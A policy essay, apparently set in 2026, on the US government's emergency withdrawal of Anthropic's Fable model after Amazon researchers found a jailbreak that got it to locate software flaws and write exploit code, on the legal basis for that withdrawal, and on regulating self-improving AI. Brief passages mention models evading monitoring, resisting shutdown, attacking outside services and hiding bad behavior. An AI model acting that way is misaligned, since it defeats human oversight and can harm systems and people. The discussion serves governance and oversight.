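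Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's filters. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

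Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. According to the paper, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion and is the only source for CAISI's opinion. But it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers, because they could get the same help from models still on sale.

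The withdrawal took a tool away without warning from customers and from defenders who were using Mythos to find flaws before attackers did. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that the episode also angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Rozenshtein points out that the ban on foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

On June 26 a second letter let selected American organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless programming requests. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick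 as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also came out on June 26, but only for a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Officials cleared a general launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

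The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Was using the model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls what American companies may send abroad. It normally publishes rules, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that certain exports now need a license. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to specific buyers in China.

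Bloomberg made the Anthropic letter public on June 16. The letter cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about such users. But the firm knows of no earlier case in which these grounds supported a license requirement for every foreign person in the world. The requirement covered people with no apparent tie to military intelligence, such as a Canadian writing software for lawyers.

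The letter would be lawful only if export law covered the model and letting a person use it counted as exporting it, and both are doubtful.

Export law covers "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another controlled item. The letter didn't say which item Fable was needed for. A model's parameters fit the definition best, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But the Trump administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that put parameters on the control list. The parameters also stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected some of its employees and hardly any of its customers.

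Fable's customers send it questions and get answers without seeing its parameters or code. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count as releasing a technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS clearly had that power already.

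The department could reply that remote use lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing a program's readable source code from the version that computers run, which is also possible but laborious. The export rules don't treat showing the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

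Rozenshtein avoids this problem by suggesting that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, which the user plainly receives. This theory fits the danger better, but the letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. To justify stopping every answer, the department would have to show that Fable's filters didn't work, which was the disputed fact. Rozenshtein still considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but the objections seem stronger, mainly because BIS's own published opinions support them.

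Other emergency powers have problems too. The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, already supports limits on some cloud services for Russia, but it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Constitution may also be an obstacle. Before the dispute, Mark and Scher (2025) argued in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting access to a model would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, which American courts rarely allow.

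Legion LegalTech, an American company with programmers in Canada, sued on June 23 to cancel the order. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". The company argued that the department had gone beyond the export and emergency statutes, and that Fable's answers were protected informational materials. Legion probably needed arguments like these to win, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual court review of an agency's reasoning.

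Legion dropped the case in July, after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court ruled on the letter, so the department could use the same approach again.

A short order can easily go unreviewed in this way. The government's earlier action against Anthropic lasted long enough for a judge to examine the evidence. In February and March the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of reasons "slim".

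### A needed power or an unwritten license

Critics say that the administration created a licensing system without a law or published rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day GPT-5.6 launched. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with the foundation about regulation, made it in August. Their best evidence is that OpenAI followed a request about GPT-5.6 that had no legal force, two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its newest product. A voluntary review can work like a license if companies are afraid to refuse it.

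Unwritten rules also make favoritism hard to detect. By August about 100 organizations had early access under unpublished criteria. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. The center offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

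The government's feud with Anthropic adds to the suspicion. The supply-chain designation came after the company refused to drop contract limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the June letter came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it proved the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities in the same way. Its request to OpenAI is some evidence that revenge wasn't the only motive, though that request came before OpenAI's launch, while Anthropic received an order after it had already launched.

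Others argue that the government needs some such power. Dario Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers find it too risky, with protection against political favoritism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that companies shouldn't decide alone which risks society bears, although it calls the June action arbitrary. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

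The best defense of the officials is that they had no better option. They believed the public could now use a powerful hacking tool, and by their account the developer had refused to withdraw it. A voluntary review can't compel a company that refuses to cooperate. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as they feared, 19 days without Fable would have been a minor harm by comparison.

A less drastic option was to have CAISI check Amazon's report first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI already provided for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI could have tried the same prompts on Fable and on weaker models, a small comparison that would probably have taken days rather than weeks. If it had found what Anthropic later reported, there would have been little reason for the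 letter. But CAISI had few staff, and the agreements didn't cover every company or give it power to stop a release. It could have advised officials on whether to act, but they would have needed some other authority to overrule a company that refused.

### Other fast routes

Federal agencies can issue a rule without first publishing a draft if they have "good cause", meaning that the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO found that agencies issued 128 major rules without a published draft from January 2013 to January 2025, about 11% of all major rules. Of these, 116 were interim final rules, which take effect before agencies invite comments. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 and usually relied on other exceptions or special statutes for the rest.

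Agencies expedited 55 rules in response to COVID-19 and cited good cause for 41. Only 18 of the 55 (33%) gave any information on costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules before the emergency. Much of the drop came from 30 rules that set up a single loan program for small businesses, because none of those rules gave this information. Of the other 25 rules, 72% did.

The more lasting problem is that 64 of the 116 interim rules never led to a final rule. Some had probably served their purpose, but others may have stayed in force without the agency ever formally answering the comments. Courts can also reject an agency's claim of good cause (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Even when the claim holds, it only lets the agency skip a step in the procedure. The agency still needs a statute that lets it regulate the subject, and the United States lacked one for AI.

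Recall powers are closer to what officials needed in June, but no law provides them for AI models. For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration can order a maker to stop distributing a device immediately if it would probably cause serious injury or death. The maker then gets a hearing within ten days, and the agency decides whether to cancel the order or turn it into a recall.

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate AI companies without a new law, because it already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. The commission was still demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. Such an investigation is useful for finding out whether a company lied about its safeguards, but it is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous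 model within days. For that, the commission would normally have to persuade a federal judge to grant an injunction.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create an emergency power specifically for AI. Large developers would have to be able to slow, restrict or shut down their models. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that members of both parties prepared to introduce the bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked outside services.

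A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. Congress would get a report, but the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

The bill would probably not have covered the Fable case. It would cover incidents in which a model resists being shut down, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal nobody gave it. It would also cover a model's unintended conduct if that conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. In the Amazon report, people tricked a model into finding software flaws, and nobody was hurt. Congress could add serious jailbreaks to the list, but it would then have to define "serious".

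| Route | Can it stop a model quickly? | What triggers it | Appeal | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Yes, if using a model counts as an export | A security risk that BIS identifies | Limited court review | None required |
| Good-cause rule | Only if a statute covers the subject | An urgent or unnecessary wait for comments | Courts | None required |
| Medical device order | Yes, but only for devices | Probable serious injury or death | Hearing within 10 days | None fixed, but the agency must decide after the hearing |
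| Consumer-protection case | Only with a court injunction | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Courts | Set by the court |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes | A covered incident | Answer within 5 days, then an appeals court | None |

### What has to exist beforehand

Speed was not the difficulty in June, since the letter arrived three days after the launch. To act as quickly and make fewer mistakes, a government would need several things in place before the next alarm:

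1. A published trigger, so that a developer can tell what would lead to an order. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules on encryption have long published the key lengths that matter while the methods of assessment stayed secret.
2. Evidence that someone other than the original informant has checked, and written reasons that the company can see.
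3. A quick appeal to someone who didn't issue the order. The Kill Switch Act's five-day deadline is fast, but the same department would hear the first appeal.
4. An end date, after which the order lapses unless officials renew it with fresh reasons.
5. A way to do less than shut everything down. An order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic couldn't separate its users, and the eventual remedy was a better filter.

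For jailbreaks, a published trigger could use a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. But companies have an interest in a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor, so the government would need to set the threshold itself.

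Checking the evidence matters because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials receive 20 alarming reports a year and one is truly serious. Their first assessment recognizes 95% of serious cases but wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average they would order 0.95 justified shutdowns a year and 1.9 mistaken ones, so the share of mistakes would be

$$\frac{1.9}{0.95 + 1.9} \approx 67\%$$

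If a second, independent assessment with the same accuracy also had to flag the report, the share of mistakes would fall to about 17%, but officials would miss about 10% of serious cases instead of 5%. In a case that looks very dangerous, they could shut the model down first and do the second assessment over the next few days. This only works if the shutdown order ends when the second assessment finds no serious danger.

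It wasn't clear in June what would end the order. An official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which Anthropic could do little about. The controls ended after Anthropic improved its filter.

De Mooy wants a time limit on pre-release reviews, after which the model could be released by default. This would protect companies from endless delay, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if an understaffed agency hadn't finished its tests. For a model that has already caused alarm, a renewable order seems safer, as long as each renewal requires new evidence and an independent judge can refuse it.

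## How self-improving AI would change each of these jobs

Legislatures, agencies and courts would cause most of the delays described so far even if AI progressed slowly. Automated AI R&D could make those delays matter more by speeding up AI progress. It could also create problems that faster government would not solve.

### The feedback loop

AI that helps build better AI doesn't guarantee ever faster progress. A shortage of chips for experiments could stall progress. Training and testing a large model takes weeks or months, however quickly somebody wrote the code. Good ideas also tend to get harder to find, because researchers use the easy ones first.

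Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these effects in one number:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* measures how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way, *χ* is the share of that gain that survives the rest of the development process, and *σ* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of an improvement grows from one generation of models to the next if *R* is above 1 and fades if *R* is below 1.

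Suppose, with invented numbers, that an improvement would make later research 12% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because the company has too few chips and human reviewers. The improvement also makes the next discoveries 8% harder. *R* is then 0.5 × 12 / 8, or 0.75. If the company fixes the shortages enough to keep 90% of the gain, *R* rises to 1.35 with the same AI. A regulator therefore could not determine whether the loop amplifies itself by testing the model alone.

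Fast progress would not show that *R* is above 1 either. A company can speed up by buying more chips while *R* stays below 1, and progress may look ordinary for some time after *R* passes 1. *R* may also drop below 1 again as ideas get harder to find.

The development cycle also limits the speed. In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can't grow by more than a factor of *R* per cycle, no matter how much research the company does. If *R* is 1.5, the limit is 2.25-fold a year with a new model every six months, and about fivefold with one every three months.

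### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that by May the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that eight times the code need not mean eight times the research, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

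If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half can't be sped up, coding eight times as fast makes the whole job

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast, and even instant coding would only double it. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. As Claude wrote more code, human review of the code became a new bottleneck.

Staff estimates are also weak evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

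Tests with a fixed goal are more convincing. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents needed 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

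Choosing what to try next is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models may remain weaker at this for a while. Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and the value of a new research direction may take months to become clear.

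METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ended in October, comes closest to measuring the whole self-improvement loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

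METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. This is its most worrying finding. It is also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

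In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. The term means roughly AI so good that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its automated ones. Before this update, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They made this large change mainly in response to one company's figures. They also wrote the update quickly and said it might contain errors.

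### Evidence from elsewhere

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". But on November 29, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress.

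Both statements could be true. If research is getting harder, AI's help may only keep progress at its old speed. AI did about three-quarters or more of the work in 91% of code changes in September, up from 44% in April, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. According to The News International, Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so more computing power may explain some of the progress. The two statements also had different audiences, and a company has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview.

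Public data point to acceleration in some fields. Epoch AI found it on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, which tests models without external tools, showed no similar acceleration, but it had little early data for comparison. AI companies' revenue is harder to interpret. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies excluding Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would have risen as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company had sped up.

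For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies, who know more about the work there but also have a greater stake in the idea. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers recruited many of them for their work on self-improvement, so the group probably took the idea more seriously than the field as a whole.

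Strong evidence shows that AI speeds up parts of AI research. The evidence that it has sped up progress as a whole is fairly good for Anthropic but weak for the industry. Nobody has shown that *R* is above 1 anywhere.

### Measuring automated AI R&D

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed that companies and outside groups track more than a dozen measures. They are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Faster AI research can widen the gap by giving people more results to check, but it can also free researchers to check them.

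| Measure | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still design and check experiments | Reading a result quickly may count as checking it |
| Share of research spending that goes to computing rather than people | Whether AI is replacing researchers | Chip prices also change it |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much control people have handed over | A person may approve AI's choice without examining it |
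| Incidents in which AI subverts its controls | Whether the systems are becoming less trustworthy | Better detection also raises the count |
| Looking back at which errors reviewers missed | Whether human checks work | Some errors never come to light |

No single measure is enough, and Chan and colleagues would worry most if several changed together, for example if AI made more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects. They also want companies to compare automation in safety research with automation in other research. Safety research may speed up less because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model tries to hide bad behavior.

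Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of it in confidence, perhaps combining the figures for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company whose research was much more automated than the rest.

### How far AI could move during one procedure

At METR's latest rate, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A rulemaking of four years, about the average in GAO's study, would then span

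$$\frac{48}{3.6} \approx 13.3 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 2^{13.3} \approx 10{,}000$$

so the horizon would grow about 10,000-fold. A 30-day review would span about a quarter of a doubling, or growth of about 20%.

If AI research speeds itself up, the doublings could get shorter. Suppose each takes 10% less time than the last. The first *n* doublings then take

$$3.6 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 36 \times (1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

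The total time stays below 36 months however large *n* gets. In this model, growth reaches its limit in three years, a year before the agency finishes its rule, so any procedure that takes longer than three years finishes too late. If ideas get harder to find and each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the last, there are still about 9 doublings in four years, or roughly 500-fold growth.

| Procedure | Steady doublings | Each 10% shorter | Each 10% longer |
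|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Shortest route for a major US rule, 10 months | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| California, from SB 1047 to SB 53, 20 months | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| Average rule in GAO's study, 48 months | 13.3 | no limit | 8.9 |

The three assumptions give nearly the same result for up to about ten months, so a government that could act within that time wouldn't need to know which one was right. A government that takes four years would have to guess.

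These are illustrations, not forecasts. If each doubling kept taking less time than the last, the horizon would be doubling about every three days by month 35, much faster than anyone can train and test a frontier model, so that assumption would have to fail before then.

A model's danger and usefulness also don't necessarily grow in proportion to its time horizon. A 10,000-fold rise from 27 hours would mean tasks that take a person about 135 years of full-time work, and nobody has a set of such tasks to test a model on. A doubling doesn't always make a rule outdated, either. A duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours could work well after 13 doublings, whereas a fixed list of test questions might be useless after three.

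### Waiting for better evidence

The earlier worked example assumed that a government could still correct its mistake after waiting two years. Waiting cost $2.5 billion on average and an early rule cost $4 billion. Now suppose that, if the product is harmful, there is a probability *q* that nobody can stop the harm by then, and that this would cost another $1,000 billion. In billions of dollars, waiting costs

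$$0.1 \times (25 + 1000q) = 2.5 + 100q$$

The early rule becomes cheaper once *q* exceeds 1.5%. (As before, this assumes that the rule works.)

If AI R&D is automated, governments might not get a later chance to act, for two reasons. Anthropic describes a possible future in which small flaws in today's models grow as the models build their successors, until people lose control of the models. Chan and colleagues warn that if a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide which capabilities to develop, with few others in a position to object.

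A government might also wait for evidence that never becomes clear. Anthropic admits that people may fail to build the tools needed to tell whether the flaws are growing or shrinking.

### Learning what happens inside the companies

Regulators' expertise would date faster, which would make slow hiring an even bigger handicap.

The companies' own staff may also understand less of what their systems do. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Suppose people once read all of a company's code. If the company now produces eight times as much code and people can read twice as much, they read a quarter of it. Even if a regulator has a right to all of the company's information, the company may not be able to explain a model's behavior.

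Even when a company has a useful figure, it may not publish it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was more certain than it was.

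Looking at each company separately could also mislead officials. In Burtsev's model, companies can speed one another up by copying methods, hiring from the same pool of people or using the same tools. If two identical companies each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own loops and each gains another 0.4 from the other, their combined *R* is 1.1, even though neither company's own loop amplifies its progress.

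### Change before release

A rule that applies when a company releases a model does not cover a model that the company uses only to build its next one. For example, the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 begins before a developer releases a model to its trusted partners, so nothing triggers the review if the developer never plans to release the model.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed gave reasons to expect more such models. Selling access helps competitors and uses up chips, and one participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Of the 20 people who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and a fifth expected public release, though the paper's summary lists 17 out of 25 as expecting more internal use. Others pointed out that companies need revenue to pay for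 their research. Both views could be right if companies sell a weaker version and keep the strongest one.

Public test results would then be out of date. Mowshowitz observes that the acceleration at Anthropic is much easier to see once its internal models are included, and that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but mainly through risk summaries that companies send every three months. At METR's rate, almost one doubling would occur between summaries.

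Approval would become harder to organize for models that do reach the public. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026, an average of 12 days apart. At that rate, an agency that took 30 days to review each model would have two or three under review at any time, which is manageable with enough staff. The advance plans used for medical devices would suit AI even less than they do now, because a company can't list changes that its AI hasn't designed yet.

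### Laws, thresholds and emergencies

The procedures for passing laws and writing rules would stay the same, but AI would advance further during each of them. Pressure on legislators would also grow, and an alarmed legislature may act within three months but still write a bad rule. Chan and colleagues think that faster progress could prompt reform, but they also expect some hasty and unenforceable restrictions.

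Compute thresholds would become outdated faster if AI mainly improved algorithms. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. If AI doubled the pace of progress, each year would bring two years' worth, and the compute needed would fall 36-fold. A capability that needed 10^26 operations would then need 10^25 after less than 8 months, compared with about 15 months at the current estimated rate. If progress came mainly from bigger training runs instead, thresholds would stay useful for much longer. Jared Kaplan's disclosure about Claude suggests that algorithms have recently mattered more.

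Emergencies might also come closer together. In June 2026, officials needed 19 days to settle the dispute over Fable. If serious alarms arrive at random four times a year, the chance that another arrives within 19 days is

$$1 - e^{-4 \times 19/365} \approx 19\%$$

With 20 alarms a year, it is 65%. The same few experts would then often have to judge two models at once, which would make them more likely to shut down a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. These alarm frequencies are invented, and better models could cause fewer alarms if safety research kept up.

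### Reasons to expect less disruption

Most people encounter AI through software or through organizations such as hospitals and employers, which adopt it slowly. Anthropic, which expects rapid progress, concedes that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates" and can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A law on hiring software has to keep up with what employers use, which may be years behind the best model inside an AI company.

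Physical bottlenecks could slow the laboratories too. Anthropic says that limits on chip production, electricity grids and connections between data centers might halt the trend, though it thinks a halt is unlikely. New chip factories and power lines take years to build. If AI progress has to wait for them, four years might be enough time for governments to make several useful rules.

Slow adoption offers less protection from misuse, because an attacker needs only one software flaw and doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. In its first weeks, Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and repairing them became harder than finding them.

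Regulators can use AI as well. It can read thousands of incident reports and try many more attacks on a model than a small team could. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems that do research leave detailed logs, and that nobody objects to monitoring them constantly, as they would with people. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they took effect. The people who wrote the code had missed those bugs.

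This help has limits. The reviewer would also have missed about two-thirds of those bugs, and a model that checks the work of related models may miss the same errors they do. If companies keep their best models internal, regulators will be checking those models with weaker ones.

### Differences in degree and in kind

An obstacle differs in kind, rather than only in degree, if a government couldn't overcome it by doing the same job faster or with more people.

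| Job | What automated AI R&D would change | Degree or kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to act | Some mistakes may be impossible to correct later | Kind, if the harm is permanent |
| Finding expert staff | Their knowledge dates faster | Degree |
| Getting inside information | The company may not understand its own systems | Kind |
| Passing laws and writing rules | AI moves further during each procedure | Degree, unless doublings keep getting much shorter |
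| Defining what a rule covers | Compute thresholds decay faster | Degree |
| Keeping a rule valid | Important new models may never be released | Kind, for rules that start at release |
| Acting in an emergency | Alarms may overlap | Degree, while people can still shut a model down |

The problem with unreleased models is the easiest of the differences in kind to fix, because legislators can write a rule that applies as soon as a company uses a model internally. A law can't make a developer understand its model, though it could require the developer to stop until it does.

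None of the differences in kind depends on a particular doubling time. If a company handed the work over to its models faster than it learned to check it, it could lose track of what they do even if progress stayed at today's pace or slowed.

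## Rules proposed for self-improving AI

Since the summer of 2026, legislators, researchers and employees of AI companies have proposed rules for AI that builds better AI. The proposals range from prison sentences for developers to oral exams for researchers. Each must specify which work it covers, how outsiders would find out about it, what would make the company stop, and what would let it start again.

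### Bans proposed in Congress

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in September 2026. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays a summary he gave to CNBC. Under the bill, it would be illegal to build AI that improves itself recursively, or that rewrites its own main goals or the safeguards people use to contain it and switch it off. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report to it.

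On-site auditors would help the agency see the work, and the agency could stop it by refusing a license. The definition looks weaker, at least in the summary. A frontier model usually helps build a successor rather than changing itself, and people set the goals and approve the results. A company could therefore argue that its engineers had built a better model with good tools and that no model had improved itself. A ban that covers this arrangement would cover most frontier development today, but a company could avoid a narrower ban by having an employee approve each step without examining it.

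Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the same month. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Superintelligence would stay banned. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim.

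The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban seems to have changed within three weeks. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. When the sponsors released the bill on September 23, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that a system would have to exceed human cognitive ability. The difference could decide whether an AI that only equals good human researchers is legal.

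The bill deals with self-improvement mainly through a list of six "precursor" traits. The first, as quoted by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, whether for the public or only inside a company.

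Schlangen objects that this would outlaw AI that people already use, and the evidence mostly supports him. The sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch without further help, and tried out improvements when he asked for them. The model wasn't very good, but the wording Schlangen quotes sets no minimum quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means Claude did most of a task after a general request, while a person supervised.

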